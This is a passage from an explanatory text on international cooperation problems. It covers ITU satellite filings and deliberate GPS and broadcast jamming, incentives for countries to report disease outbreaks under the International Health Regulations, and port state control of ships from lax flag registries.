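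A conference in 1977 adopted such a plan for television satellites over Europe, Africa and much of Asia. The economist Levin called the plan rigid and "overspecified" and looked for ways to persuade developing countries to give up this kind of planning. Another proposal would have moved rich countries to higher frequencies, where equipment cost more, and left the lower ones to poor countries. The rich countries resisted to protect their existing investments, and the proposal's supporters withdrew it. Two more conferences, in 1985 and 1988, gave every country at least one reserved position in certain bands, but the first-come rule still applied to most other satellites.

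This outcome largely supports Krasner. Both sides wanted a single register, and the states with satellites kept the rule that suited them in the bands they used most. But developing countries had a majority of the votes in the ITU and won something they could never have gained by launching satellites, so power here included voting power.

### Satellites that exist only on paper

ITU protects whoever files first, and a claim costs little to make, which encourages speculation. Suppose a government pays $100,000 to prepare and file a claim to an orbital position that would be worth $20 million if somebody used it. The government gains on average if it has more than a 0.5 percent chance of using or renting out the position. Most of the harm falls on later applicants, who must negotiate around a satellite that may never fly, and on ITU's staff, who must examine the claim along with all the real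 ones. In the late 1980s Tonga, which had no satellites, claimed 16 positions. It kept six after other operators protested, and set about renting them out.

All governments would be better off if each filed only for satellites it meant to launch, but each gains by filing extra claims whatever the others do. The register solves a coordination problem, but the competition for places in it has become a prisoner's dilemma. This combination fits Fearon's criticism of Krasner for making scholars choose between the two games.

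By March 2026, ITU was taking 14 months, instead of the required four, to process the requests that start negotiations over a new satellite. The trade publication Space Intel Report later reported a backlog of more than 4,000 satellite filings. Speculative filings contributed to the delay, but so did companies' plans for very large networks and a temporary hiring freeze at ITU.

ITU has tried to make it harder for governments to hold on to frequencies they aren't using. A government loses its place in the register if no satellite is using the frequencies by a deadline, and operators of large networks must launch them in stages. At the July 2026 meeting, five governments asked for more time. The Board refused Australia, whose operator had knowingly picked an unproven design, and told the other four to send more evidence. It also deleted a Chinese satellite network from the register after China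 ignored a request and two reminders to prove that the network was operating. ITU can enforce these deadlines because it controls the register. A place in it matters to a company that wants protection from interference, but the threat of losing one does not deter a government that is jamming somebody else.

### Interference as a goal

Even between ordinary radio stations, interference can hurt one country more than the other, whereas the coordination game assumes it hurts both about equally. For years Italian FM stations have disrupted broadcasts in neighbouring countries, because Italy never fully carried out a 1984 agreement on who may use which frequencies. Closing the stations would anger their owners and listeners in Italy, while much of the benefit would go to listeners in France or Slovenia. These incentives resemble those of a costly safety standard, and the Board has made little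 progress. In July 2026 it said it was deeply disappointed and blamed Italy's decision not to apply the agreement. Italy wants a more even division of frequencies, so the dispute is also about the terms.

The incentive to avoid interference fails when a government gains more from disrupting its neighbour's signal than from having a clear channel. Suppose the state with the worse frequency gets 3 from a clear channel and 5 from disrupting its neighbour. It does better by interfering, even if it ruins its own service. If it has no service on that frequency, any benefit from disruption is enough reason to interfere, and the neighbour cannot retaliate by jamming the same frequency.

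Iran jammed foreign television after its disputed presidential election of June 2009. Signals from its territory disrupted BBC Persian and other channels carried by Eutelsat, a satellite operator based in Paris. The jammer sends noise up to the satellite on the channel's frequency, and the satellite relays it to every viewer, including those in other countries. France complained to ITU, and in March 2010 the Board asked Iran to find and eliminate the source as a matter of highest priority. Eutelsat was still protesting against jamming from Iran in October 2012. Krasner found no regime for broadcasting across borders, because governments disagree about whether a foreign station has any right to reach their citizens.

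Jamming satellite navigation endangers many more people. A GPS signal travels about 20,000 kilometres and is extremely faint when it arrives, so a modest transmitter on the ground can jam it by drowning it out. Spoofing means sending a false signal that makes a receiver calculate the wrong position. Both can stop a drone or guided weapon from finding its target, but they also affect any airliner in range.

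North Korea, which has very little air traffic of its own to disrupt, has repeatedly jammed GPS signals in the airspace around Incheon, South Korea's main airport. In April 2025, ICAO's Council complained that the interference had continued since 2 October 2024 despite its earlier decisions, the aviation site ALA reported. ICAO's rules give members no way to shut down the transmitters, so the Council could only urge North Korea to comply.

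Russia has more to lose because its own airlines and ships use satellite navigation, but it also has more to protect. In July 2025 the ITU's Board recorded that Russia was deliberately jamming receivers in the Baltic region to protect its infrastructure. According to de Selding's *Russia to international regulators*, Russia told the Board that states using civilian satellites to help Ukraine's armed forces had forfeited the right to protest. The Board replied that a war between two countries does not release either from its obligations to others. The Board has also urged Ukraine to follow the rules, after Russia complained of deliberate interference from Ukrainian territory with a satellite carrying Russian television.

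Latvia and Finland took their evidence against Russia to the ICAO Council in June 2025. The Council gave Russia 30 days to stop, and Russia did not reply, according to the Latvian Civil Aviation Agency. On 3 October the Assembly endorsed the Council's finding that interference from North Korea and Russian territory broke the Chicago Convention (ICAO, 2025). It also declined to return Russia to the Council, though The Star's *UN aviation assembly closes with rebuke of Russia over satellite navigation jamming* (2025) does not link that vote to the jamming. Russia has denied the accusations by Estonia and Finland.

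By March 2026 Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were reporting that the interference had also disrupted mobile phone networks, and in July Lithuania said that Russia had still not answered its complaints. In late November a new wave hit the area around Stockholm, Helsinki and Tallinn. A Finnair flight approaching Kuopio had to climb away before it could land, according to Katola's *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (2026). A Danish naval officer mainly suspected Russia, and an analyst thought that the signals over Stockholm came from a ship with its tracker switched off. Sweden's transport agency would not blame any state without concrete evidence, according to InternetUA's *У Балтійському регіоні зафіксували масштабні збої GPS* (2026). If jammers do move to sea, proving who is responsible will be harder, and any penalty would come later or not at all.

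### How often aircraft lose their signal

Airlines lost GPS an estimated 59 times per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 31 in 2022, according to IATA data reported by the Indian newspaper Telangana Today. Most of that increase came before 2025. IATA's *Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) put the 2025 rate only slightly above that of 2024, though late reports could still raise the 2025 figure. Another IATA database, of incident reports, shows 67% more jamming and 193% more spoofing in 2025 than in 2023, according to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* (2026).

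Totals are less certain because crews report only some incidents. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach to an airport. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) repeats an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher, which would be about 300,000. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ gives an industry figure of more than 430,000 jamming and spoofing incidents for 2024, so the 300,000 estimate is at least plausible.

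The interference has not raised the overall accident rate, which fell from 1.42 per million flights in 2024 to 1.32 in 2025, according to Ssenono in *Global airline safety improves in 2025 despite rise in fatalities*. Airliners have other ways to navigate, and crews are learning to work around the problem. In July 2026 EASA (2026) gave pilots and controllers standard phrases for discussing it on the radio. So far the jamming has mostly caused extra work and reduced safety margins for other countries, which may be one reason none of them has imposed a penalty large enough to stop it.

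### A jamming dispute that ended

Jordan complained to ITU in 2024 about interference with satellite navigation from west of its borders, and Egypt later made a similar complaint. Israel at first said it could find no matching source on its territory. After ITU brought the three governments together in July 2025, Israel promised to transmit only when there was an imminent and verifiable threat to human life or critical infrastructure, and for no more than 15 minutes at a time. By its last meeting of 2025, the Board had received no further complaints and considered the matter resolved.

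Israel could talk to both neighbours and kept the right to jam during an attack, so it probably gave up little by making the promise. Russia would give up much more by accepting a similar limit, because Ukrainian drones can threaten its ports and refineries for hours at a time. The ITU used much the same tools in both disputes: complaints, meetings and public criticism. They worked when the government could do without most of the jamming, but failed when it was relying on the jamming to protect itself.

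## Disease reporting: why the first country to report an outbreak can lose by it

A new disease is harder to trace than a jammer's signal, which neighbouring governments can locate without help from the state that runs the jammer. For the first days or weeks, the government of the country where the disease starts may be the only one with evidence of it. The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, require that government to report the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency. The warning gives every other country time to prepare, but the reporting country may lose exports and tourists within days. The duty to report is therefore a costly safety standard.

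### What the regulations require

Before 2007 the regulations required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. A revision adopted in 2005 extended the duty to any event that might become an international emergency. WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* explains that a government must assess an event with a decision tool and, if the event qualifies, notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus, and human influenza caused by a new subtype always qualify. The government must also report any other event that meets at least two of four criteria: its effect on public health is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it is likely to spread abroad, or other states are likely to restrict travel or trade because of it.

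Because of the last question, a state's legal duty to report grows stronger as other states become more likely to close their borders, but so does its economic reason not to report.

The 24 hours start when the government has assessed the outbreak, not when the first patient falls ill, so a government that is slow to assess also postpones its deadline. An official interviewed for *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (Talwar, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) described confirming an outbreak and responding to it first, then sending WHO a letter a week or two later.

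In return, the reporting state gets a promise that other states will limit their restrictions. Article 43 of WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) lets other states go further than WHO recommends, but their measures must have a scientific basis and must not restrict traffic more than any reasonably available alternative that would protect people equally well. A state that turns away travellers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must send WHO its reasons. WHO can ask it to reconsider but cannot penalize it.

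This promise is itself a costly safety standard. A minister who keeps the border open will take the blame if the disease arrives, while everyone shares the benefit of a better chance that the next country will report promptly. Worsnop (2017) argues in *Provoking Barriers* that states have reason to conceal outbreaks because other states cannot credibly commit to not putting up barriers once the news is out. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, nearly 25% of states put up barriers.

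### Four outbreaks

When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its South American neighbours immediately banned its food products. Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the disease cost it in health care and lost work, according to Malani and Laxminarayan's *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (2007). Reporting caused only part of that loss, because cholera infected more than 300,000 people in Peru that year and no government could have hidden an outbreak of that size for long. The loss from reporting early includes only what a country could have avoided or postponed by keeping quiet.

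**SARS, 2002–03.** The outbreak began in southern China on 16 November 2002, and local officials told the health ministry in Beijing about a cluster of unusual pneumonia that month. The ministry informed WHO on 11 February 2003, 87 days after the outbreak began, reporting 300 cases and 5 deaths. Later in February, an infected doctor spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 people, including travellers bound for Toronto, Singapore and Vietnam. China did not let WHO's experts into the province until early April. The disease infected more than 8,000 people in 29 countries and cost the world economy an estimated $30 billion to $100 billion, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*. Yet the regulations did not require China to report SARS, because they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

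By the time of COVID-19, the revised regulations required countries to report such an outbreak. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The next day, WHO asked the government to verify it, and received an answer on 3 January. Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the disease was passing from person to person. According to Talwar and colleagues, local delays in reporting the outbreak and its extent set back the global response by several weeks.

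When WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, it advised against restrictions on travel and trade. Governments imposed them anyway, and within days the United States had barred most foreigners who had recently been in China. Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision* that the regulations have a design flaw, because the information WHO circulates to help states protect themselves can also prompt the border measures that the regulations are meant to limit.

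South African scientists identified a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, Omicron, and the country reported it to WHO on 24 November 2021, in line with the regulations. Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries the next day, and the European Union and the United States soon followed with their own restrictions. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for being good at detecting variants. Dutch laboratories then found Omicron in samples taken before the bans began, so the variant had already reached Europe. The American restrictions lasted until the end of December.

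Several of the countries under the bans, including Malawi and Mozambique, had not reported any cases of Omicron. South Africa would not necessarily have avoided a ban by staying silent, so its decision to report looks slightly less unwise.

### A model of the decision to report

*Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) models the decision to report an outbreak as a game between a country, its trading partners and WHO. In the simplest version, which the 2007 draft sets out in full, the country first decides how much to spend on looking for disease. If it finds an outbreak, it decides whether to report it. After a report, WHO provides medical help and the trading partners impose sanctions, meaning any cut in trade or travel, even if it isn't meant as punishment. The outbreak then either fades or grows into an epidemic.

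Let *y* be the country's own loss from an epidemic, *p*(0) the chance of one without help, *p*(*c*) the lower chance with help worth *c*, and *S* the loss from sanctions. The country reports if

*S* ≤ [*p*(0) − *p*(*c*)] × *y*.

Suppose an epidemic would cost a country $4 billion, and reporting the outbreak would bring help that cuts the chance of an epidemic from 30% to 10%. Reporting is then worth 20% of $4 billion, or $0.8 billion. If reporting would also bring sanctions that cost the country $1 billion, it keeps quiet.

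If an epidemic would cost other countries $20 billion, the same help saves them $4 billion on average, and more if restrictions slow the spread. Trading partners also lose perhaps another $1 billion from sanctions, but the report is still clearly worth making for the world as a whole. The cost to the reporting country is greater than its own benefit but less than the total benefit, as in the prisoner's dilemma with *b* = 4 and *c* = 5.

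A silent country may also suffer sanctions, because trading partners know it could be hiding an outbreak or could have missed one. If *R* is the loss from these sanctions, the country's decision depends on *S* − *R*, the extra loss from reporting. Any one of the three changes in the next table would be enough to make the country report.

| Situation | Value of help to the country ($ billion) | Extra sanctions after a report ($ billion) | Does it report? |
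|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 1.0 | No |
| Better help cuts the chance of an epidemic to 2% | 1.12 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Sanctions after a report fall to $0.6 billion | 0.80 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Silent countries already lose $0.3 billion | 0.80 | 0.7 | Yes |

The most surprising result, in the last row, is that sanctions based on fear of an undetected outbreak encourage reporting, because a country already under them has less to lose by reporting one. Malani and Laxminarayan give examples from animal disease, where importers often act before any person is ill. Vietnam banned poultry from 16 countries in 2005, before those countries had found bird flu. American beef exports fell 80% in 2003 after mad cow disease appeared in the United States, although no person had caught it there.

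Better tests can make matters worse. Let θ be the chance that a positive test is correct. Help is useless against an outbreak that doesn't exist, so the country now reports if

*S* − *R* ≤ θ × [*p*(0) − *p*(*c*)] × *y*.

With a poor test, θ might be 0.6, which makes reporting worth $0.48 billion. Trading partners don't fully trust a positive result or a country's silence, so they might impose $0.7 billion of sanctions after a report and $0.3 billion without one. Reporting then adds $0.4 billion in sanctions, which is less than it is worth, so the country reports. A better test raises θ to 0.9 and the value of reporting to $0.72 billion. But trading partners now take a report more seriously and find silence more reassuring. If the sanctions change to $1 billion and $0.1 billion, reporting adds $0.9 billion in sanctions, which is more than it is worth, and the country keeps quiet. Better tests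 would help with other numbers, but this example shows that they don't always.

Sanctions also affect whether a country looks for disease. In the basic version of the model, a country spends more on surveillance only while each extra dollar raises its expected net gain from reporting by more than a dollar. If it never gains from reporting, it spends nothing, so weak laboratories can result partly from weak incentives. Foreign money for laboratories can improve detection, but it can't change what the country does with a positive result. The effect of sanctions on surveillance is smaller in reality than in the model, where a country can do nothing about an outbreak without foreign help. Real governments also look for disease so they can treat their own citizens.

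Lighter sanctions can do harm, because restrictions can slow an epidemic. In the model, when trading partners are made to take more account of the harm their restrictions cause, they restrict less and more people die after a reported outbreak. In *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks*, Laxminarayan and Malani (2009) therefore favour better medical help, and perhaps payments to offset the losses, over limits on sanctions. They also suggest tying restrictions to the size of the outbreak when it is reported, so that a country gains by reporting early. By contrast, Article 43 is meant to limit sanctions and offers the reporting country no compensation.

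The draft also suggests that if WHO inspections could credibly measure each country's risk of an outbreak, the safest countries would ask to be inspected to escape precautionary sanctions. The countries left uninspected would then look riskier on average, so the next safest would have reason to ask too. Under certain conditions, this would continue until only the riskiest country refused.

In the model, a country decides only once whether to report an outbreak, so it cannot build a reputation for honesty. The simplest version also assumes that nobody else can reveal the outbreak.

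### Late detection or concealment

A late report can mean that a government hid an outbreak or that it didn't know about one. The first patient in West Africa's Ebola epidemic probably fell ill in December 2013, but laboratories did not identify the virus until March 2014, a delay about as long as China's with SARS. Think Global Health blames weak surveillance for the delay in West Africa. Both explanations can apply to the same outbreak at different times, since the affected governments understated the extent of Ebola for months once they knew they had it.

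In 2010 Chan and colleagues studied 281 outbreaks from 1996 to 2009 that had appeared in WHO's public bulletins. They used the bulletins and other sources to estimate when each outbreak started, when it was discovered and when the public first heard of it. The median time from the start of an outbreak was 23 days to discovery and 32 days to the first public report. Both delays were getting shorter, by about 7.3% and 6.2% a year.

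*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) extended the data to 347 outbreaks. The median time to discovery fell to 20 days, but the time to public communication stayed at 32 days. The yearly improvements were smaller over the longer period, at 5.5% for discovery and 2.5% for communication.

| WHO region | Median days from start to discovery | Median days from start to public communication |
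|---|---|---|
| Africa | 27 | 43 |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 26 | 39 |
| Europe | 20 | 31 |
| Americas | 18 | 23 |
| South-East Asia | 13 | 15 |
| Western Pacific | 5 | 19 |
| All regions | 20 | 32 |

Except in the Western Pacific, most of the delay seems to come before anyone recognises the outbreak, which suggests that detection is usually the larger problem. The delay after discovery includes any concealment, but it also includes laboratory work and honest doubt. The date an outbreak becomes public is also a poor measure of what a government did, because it may come from a news report or a doctor's post on ProMED, an online network that collects outbreak reports, rather than from the government.

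One comparison in the data does look like concealment, though the estimates are uncertain. Governments in the least democratic quarter of countries seem to have discovered outbreaks sooner than those in the most democratic quarter (a median delay of 10 days, against 17) but communicated them later (32.5 days, against 23). The two middle groups do not fit a simple trend, and Kluberg and colleagues saw nothing noteworthy in the estimates.

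The same study compared outbreaks before and after the revised regulations took effect in June 2007. The rate of discovery was 84% higher afterwards, while the rate of communication did not change significantly. The regulations may not have caused even the faster discovery. The difference in discovery rates was larger when the researchers split the data at June 2005, two years before the new rules applied. SARS had already prompted governments to improve their surveillance, and the internet was spreading.

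Worsnop (2019), in *Concealing Disease*, used data on how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 to test whether delays came from inability or unwillingness to report. Both contributed. Worsnop concludes that better surveillance may not be enough unless governments also lose less, economically and politically, when they report. Political openness seems to matter as well. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* compares the dates of ProMED posts with those of WHO's own reports and finds that the gap was linked to civil liberties and human development. It could not separate openness from good communications, which often go together.

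Field workers describe both problems. Talwar and colleagues surveyed 56 epidemiologists, either trained or in training, who worked in 19 countries and territories.

| Barrier to reporting | Share who said it had a high impact (%) |
|---|---|
| Too few staff | 50.0 |
| Lack of laboratory resources | 48.2 |
| Fear of punishment or blame | 42.9 |
| Fear of media exposure | 41.1 |
| Pressure not to report | 39.3 |
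| Fear of losing trade or tourism | 35.7 |

The sample is small and consists of volunteers, so the order of the barriers means little. But the interviews show that much of the concealment happens inside countries. One interviewee had investigated cholera in a tourist town that did not want to declare an outbreak. Another said that provincial officials had blocked a report of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, because it could cause trouble for the head of the provincial hospital. A national government can be willing to inform WHO and still not hear about an outbreak in time, because it depends on a first report from the town or province that loses by reporting.

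### When a report brings vaccines

Meningitis in Africa is a better test of incentives, because the consequences of reporting changed twice. After an outbreak in 1987 during the Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia began requiring vaccination for pilgrims. The vaccine cost $55, too much for many travellers, and Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on people from countries with the disease. Governments therefore had a reason not to report it. In 1996, after a large outbreak south of the Sahara, WHO and its partners set up a scheme that supplied subsidized vaccine to countries whose reported cases passed a threshold.

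*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examined how many of 54 African countries reported any cases each year. Relative to the earlier trend, the share reporting cases fell by 5 percentage points a year under the Saudi rule and rose by about 6 points a year under the vaccine scheme. Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, showed no similar change.

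Countries outside the "meningitis belt", where the disease is most common, accounted for most of the decline. Before 1980, countries in the belt had reported on average more than four times as many cases as those outside it, so nobody would have believed a sudden claim to have none. Governments with a history of small outbreaks could hide one more easily.

If the Saudi rule had reduced the disease itself by getting more people vaccinated, the countries with the most cases should also have shown a clear decline, but theirs was much smaller. The vaccine scheme came with a standard method for reporting meningitis, which would have raised the numbers even if incentives hadn't changed. But the new method would probably have had most effect inside the belt, and the increase was larger outside it. Once the researchers allowed for changes in measles reporting, the decline under the Saudi rule was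 only marginally significant, while the increase under the vaccine scheme was more robust. There is therefore stronger evidence that help encourages reporting than that the threat of restrictions discourages it.

### Why silence is harder to keep

The revised regulations allow WHO to act on reports from doctors, journalists and websites, as it did with the notice from Wuhan. It can ask the government concerned to verify a report, and the government must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses to cooperate and the danger is serious enough, WHO can share what it knows with other states.

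This weakens the case for concealment. In the first example above, the country kept quiet because sanctions would cost it $1 billion and help was worth only $0.8 billion. If there is an even chance that the news will leak and bring the same sanctions, silence costs $0.5 billion on average. Reporting then costs only $0.5 billion more than silence, which is less than the help is worth, so the country does better to report and get help early. Malani and Laxminarayan likewise find that unofficial reports are less likely than better tests to discourage disclosure.

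But many rumours are false, and the true ones may come too late. WHO must normally tell the government where it got the information, which can expose a doctor or journalist to punishment. The internet has also made it easier to spread the news of an outbreak than to find one, and a village clinic without a laboratory may not be able to identify the disease.

### The 2024 amendments and the Pandemic Agreement

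After COVID-19, states amended the regulations and began to negotiate a separate treaty. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024. They create a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency" and require each state to have an authority that coordinates how it carries out the regulations. They also commit states to wider access to vaccines and set up a mechanism to help poorer countries find funding, but there is still no penalty for violating Article 43.

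Amendments bind every state that does not reject them in time. According to WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), most states had until 19 July 2025 to reject the changes, which took effect on 19 September for those that did not. Four states that had rejected an earlier set of amendments had until March 2026. The United States sent its rejection on 18 July 2025, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025), and Italy also rejected the amendments, according to 9colonne's *USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations*. The American government said the amendments threatened its right to set its own health policy. Both countries are still bound by the existing duty to report within 24 hours.

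The new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, deals more directly with what a country gets for sharing information. The Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025 but left an annex for later, and states cannot sign it until the annex is ready. Under the annex, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and in return get access to the vaccines, tests and medicines that companies develop from them. Developing countries have pressed for such a bargain since the 2000s, when Indonesia demanded access to vaccines in exchange for its bird flu samples.

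States missed their original deadline of May 2026. In September they were still negotiating what a country must do when it detects a pathogen, which laboratories and databases should take part, and which pathogens the system should cover (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, joined the leadership of the talks in November (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). States now aim to finish in time for the Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

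The meningitis scheme suggests that such a bargain could work if the vaccines arrive. But a new disease has no vaccine when the first country reports it, and other countries can ban flights the next day. The reporting government would have to accept a sure loss now in return for a share of a vaccine that companies might produce months later.

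## Shipping: states that register ships and neglect to police them

A flag state that inspects ships strictly can lose business, much as a country that reports an outbreak can lose trade. An owner who dislikes strict inspection can move a ship to another country's register and keep trading on the same routes. Some flag states earn fees from thousands of ships that seldom visit them, and if one of those ships sinks or spills its cargo, most of the harm falls on other countries. The countries where these ships dock have therefore taken on much of the inspection.

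### What a flag state owes

On the high seas, a ship generally answers to its flag state alone. Article 94 of the *UN Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1982) requires the flag state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over its ships in administrative, technical and social matters. The flag state must keep a register, apply its own law to each ship and crew, and take measures to ensure safety at sea, covering the ship's construction and equipment and the crew's training. A qualified surveyor must examine each ship before registration and at intervals afterwards. If another state has clear grounds to believe that a flag state is neglecting a ship, it can report the facts, and the flag state must investigate, though Article 94 provides no penalty if it fails to.

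The conventions of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, set the detailed requirements. SOLAS covers matters such as fire protection and lifeboats, MARPOL covers pollution, and STCW covers crew training. The flag state certifies that each ship meets these requirements. Most flag states delegate much of this work to classification societies, which are private bodies that survey ships and set technical standards for them. The shipowner usually chooses and pays the society. IMO audits its member states but cannot fine them or detain their ships.

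### Why an open registry has little reason to be strict

Some countries register only ships with domestic owners or crews. Others run open registries, which accept foreign-owned or foreign-controlled ships. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands have the largest open registries. The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but FAO, the UN agency that covers food and fishing, says neither law nor practice has defined the term. A 1986 treaty would have set standards for registration, but it needs 40 states with a quarter of the world's tonnage to take effect and had only 15 states by March 2020, according to IMO's *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*.

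Suppose a registry charges $20,000 a year for each ship. Inspecting a ship properly costs the registry $8,000 a year and reveals faults that cost the owner $100,000 a year to fix. The repairs prevent accidents that would cost other people $300,000 a year on average, but only 2% of that, or $6,000, would fall on the flag state. The world as a whole benefits from spending $108,000 to avoid $300,000 of harm. But the flag state spends $8,000 to save itself $6,000, so it loses $2,000 a year on each ship it inspects, even if no owner moves to another registry.

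If a rival registry skips the inspections, some owners will move there, because each saves $100,000 a year. That is five times the registration fee, so the strict registry could not keep the ship even by registering it for free. When the ship leaves, the registry loses $12,000 a year in fees after inspection costs. The ship stays in the same condition, so the flag state does not get its $6,000 of extra safety either. ITF's *Flag state performance* makes a similar point, that reputable flags can put an owner at a competitive disadvantage. ITF is a federation of transport unions that has long campaigned against open registries, but its claim follows from the owner's costs.

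These incentives are worse than those in the two-state prisoner's dilemma, where each state can punish the other by ceasing to comply. France cannot punish a distant flag state by neglecting to police French ships, because few French ships pass that state's coast, and some flag states, such as Mongolia, have no coast.

Foreign crews bear some of the harm too. Owners in financial trouble sometimes abandon a ship, leaving the crew without pay, supplies or a way home. Governments and unions reported a record 409 new cases in 2025, according to the *LEG 113 meeting summary* (2026) from LISCR, the Virginia-based company that runs Liberia's registry. In many of these cases, the ship lacked the financial security that the Maritime Labour Convention requires in case of abandonment. The flag state is responsible for checking that ships have it.

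### How ports took on the inspections

A foreign ship in port is within the port state's territory, so the port state can inspect and detain it. This practice, called port state control, developed in response to flag states' failure to exercise effective control, as the handbook chapter *Flag States* explains. In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker under the Liberian flag, ran aground off Brittany and spilled its cargo of more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), an agreement to inspect ships by common rules and share the results. It now has 28 members, including Canada, though Russia's membership has been suspended since May 2022. There are eight other regional agreements, and the United States Coast Guard runs its own programme.

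The regional agreements address a smaller version of the flag states' problem, this time among ports. If Rotterdam alone became strict, some ships would unload in Antwerp, and Dutch port companies would complain. Common rules remove most of the advantage a port gains by being lax, and shared records mean that a ship can't hide its inspection history by going to a neighboring port.

An inspector first checks the ship's certificates and general condition, then looks more closely if there are clear grounds for doubt. The owner has to correct minor faults by a deadline. If a fault makes the ship unsafe to sail, the port state detains the ship until the owner repairs the fault. The Paris states can also ban a ship from all their ports. They did so 45 times from 2023 to 2025, including 33 times after repeated detentions and 11 times because the ship had not gone to a repair yard as required.

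The flag's record affects how often inspectors come aboard. Each ship has a risk profile that depends partly on whether its flag is on the White, Grey or Black List, which the Paris MoU publishes every year. Under a system introduced in 2011, a low-risk ship can go two or three years between routine inspections, while a high-risk ship can expect one about every six months.

In the example above, the owner saved $100,000 a year under a lax flag. Suppose a detention costs $200,000 in lost earnings. If inspectors check the neglected ship twice a year and detain it after 30% of inspections, the owner loses an average of $120,000 a year and would do better to maintain the ship under a strict flag. A ship that calls in the region half as often may face only one inspection a year, which cuts the expected loss to $60,000 and makes the lax flag cheaper again.

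Registries also respond to the rankings. Cyprus sent shipowners a 51-page analysis of its fleet's inspections and detentions from 2023 to 2025, including the faults they should address, according to Maritime Cyprus' *Cyprus Fleet Port State Control Performance 2023* (2026). A place on the White List helps a registry attract owners because they want their ships to spend less time under inspection.

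A flag state cannot shield its shipowners from the conventions' requirements by staying out. Under SOLAS, MARPOL and STCW, port states must give ships from non-parties "no more favourable treatment" than ships from parties, so inspectors hold both to the same requirements. For ships that need these ports, the rule removes most of the advantage of staying out, which was the harder problem in Barrett's model. It also helped spread the tanker equipment rules that almost every owner obeyed.

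### Detentions and flag rankings

Inspectors under the Paris MoU carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025, according to its *Port State Control* (2026). They found at least one fault in 60% of them and detained the ship in 688, or 4.18%. Inspectors under the Tokyo agreement, which covers much of Asia and the Pacific, carried out 35,546 inspections that year, according to World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*.

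| Year | Inspections in the Paris region | Detentions | Detention rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 17,849 | 691 | 3.87 |
| 2017 | 17,928 | 698 | 3.89 |
| 2018 | 17,961 | 575 | 3.20 |
| 2019 | 17,918 | 536 | 2.99 |
| 2020 | 13,169 | 387 | 2.94 |
| 2021 | 15,402 | 538 | 3.49 |
| 2022 | 17,307 | 739 | 4.27 |
| 2023 | 16,779 | 647 | 3.86 |
| 2024 | 16,509 | 666 | 4.03 |
| 2025 | 16,474 | 688 | 4.18 |

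The detention rate is still less than half its 2000 level, which was above 9%, but it has risen by about 40% since 2019. The Paris MoU treats the increase as a possible sign of declining standards, though it found no particular type of fault behind the rise. Detention rates are an imperfect measure of safety, because inspectors who get better at picking out bad ships will detain more of them even if the fleet hasn't changed. Better targeting is unlikely to explain much of the recent rise, since the targeting system was already in place in 2019.

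The flag rankings use three years of inspections and a yardstick of 7%. For a flag with *N* inspections, the statistical margin around the yardstick is

*m* = 0.5 + 1.645 × √(*N* × 0.07 × 0.93).

A flag goes on the Black List if its detentions exceed 0.07*N* + *m*, where *N* is its number of inspections and *m* is a margin for chance. It goes on the White List if they are below 0.07*N* − *m*, and on the Grey List if they are in between. The margin keeps a small flag from being blacklisted because of a few chance detentions. Panama had 338 detentions in 5,731 inspections from 2023 to 2025, which is below both the 7% level of 401 and the White List limit of 369.

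The latest ranking puts 40 flags on the White List, 19 on the Grey List and 10 on the Black List. It took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Hansa's *Paris MoU sees an increase in the number of ships detained*. The next table shows the three largest open registries and the three flags with the worst scores.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–25 | Detentions, 2023–25 | Detention rate (%) | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
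| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2 | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4 | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9 | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2 | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8 | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9 | Black |

The ten flags on the Black List accounted for about 5% of inspections and 20% of detentions.

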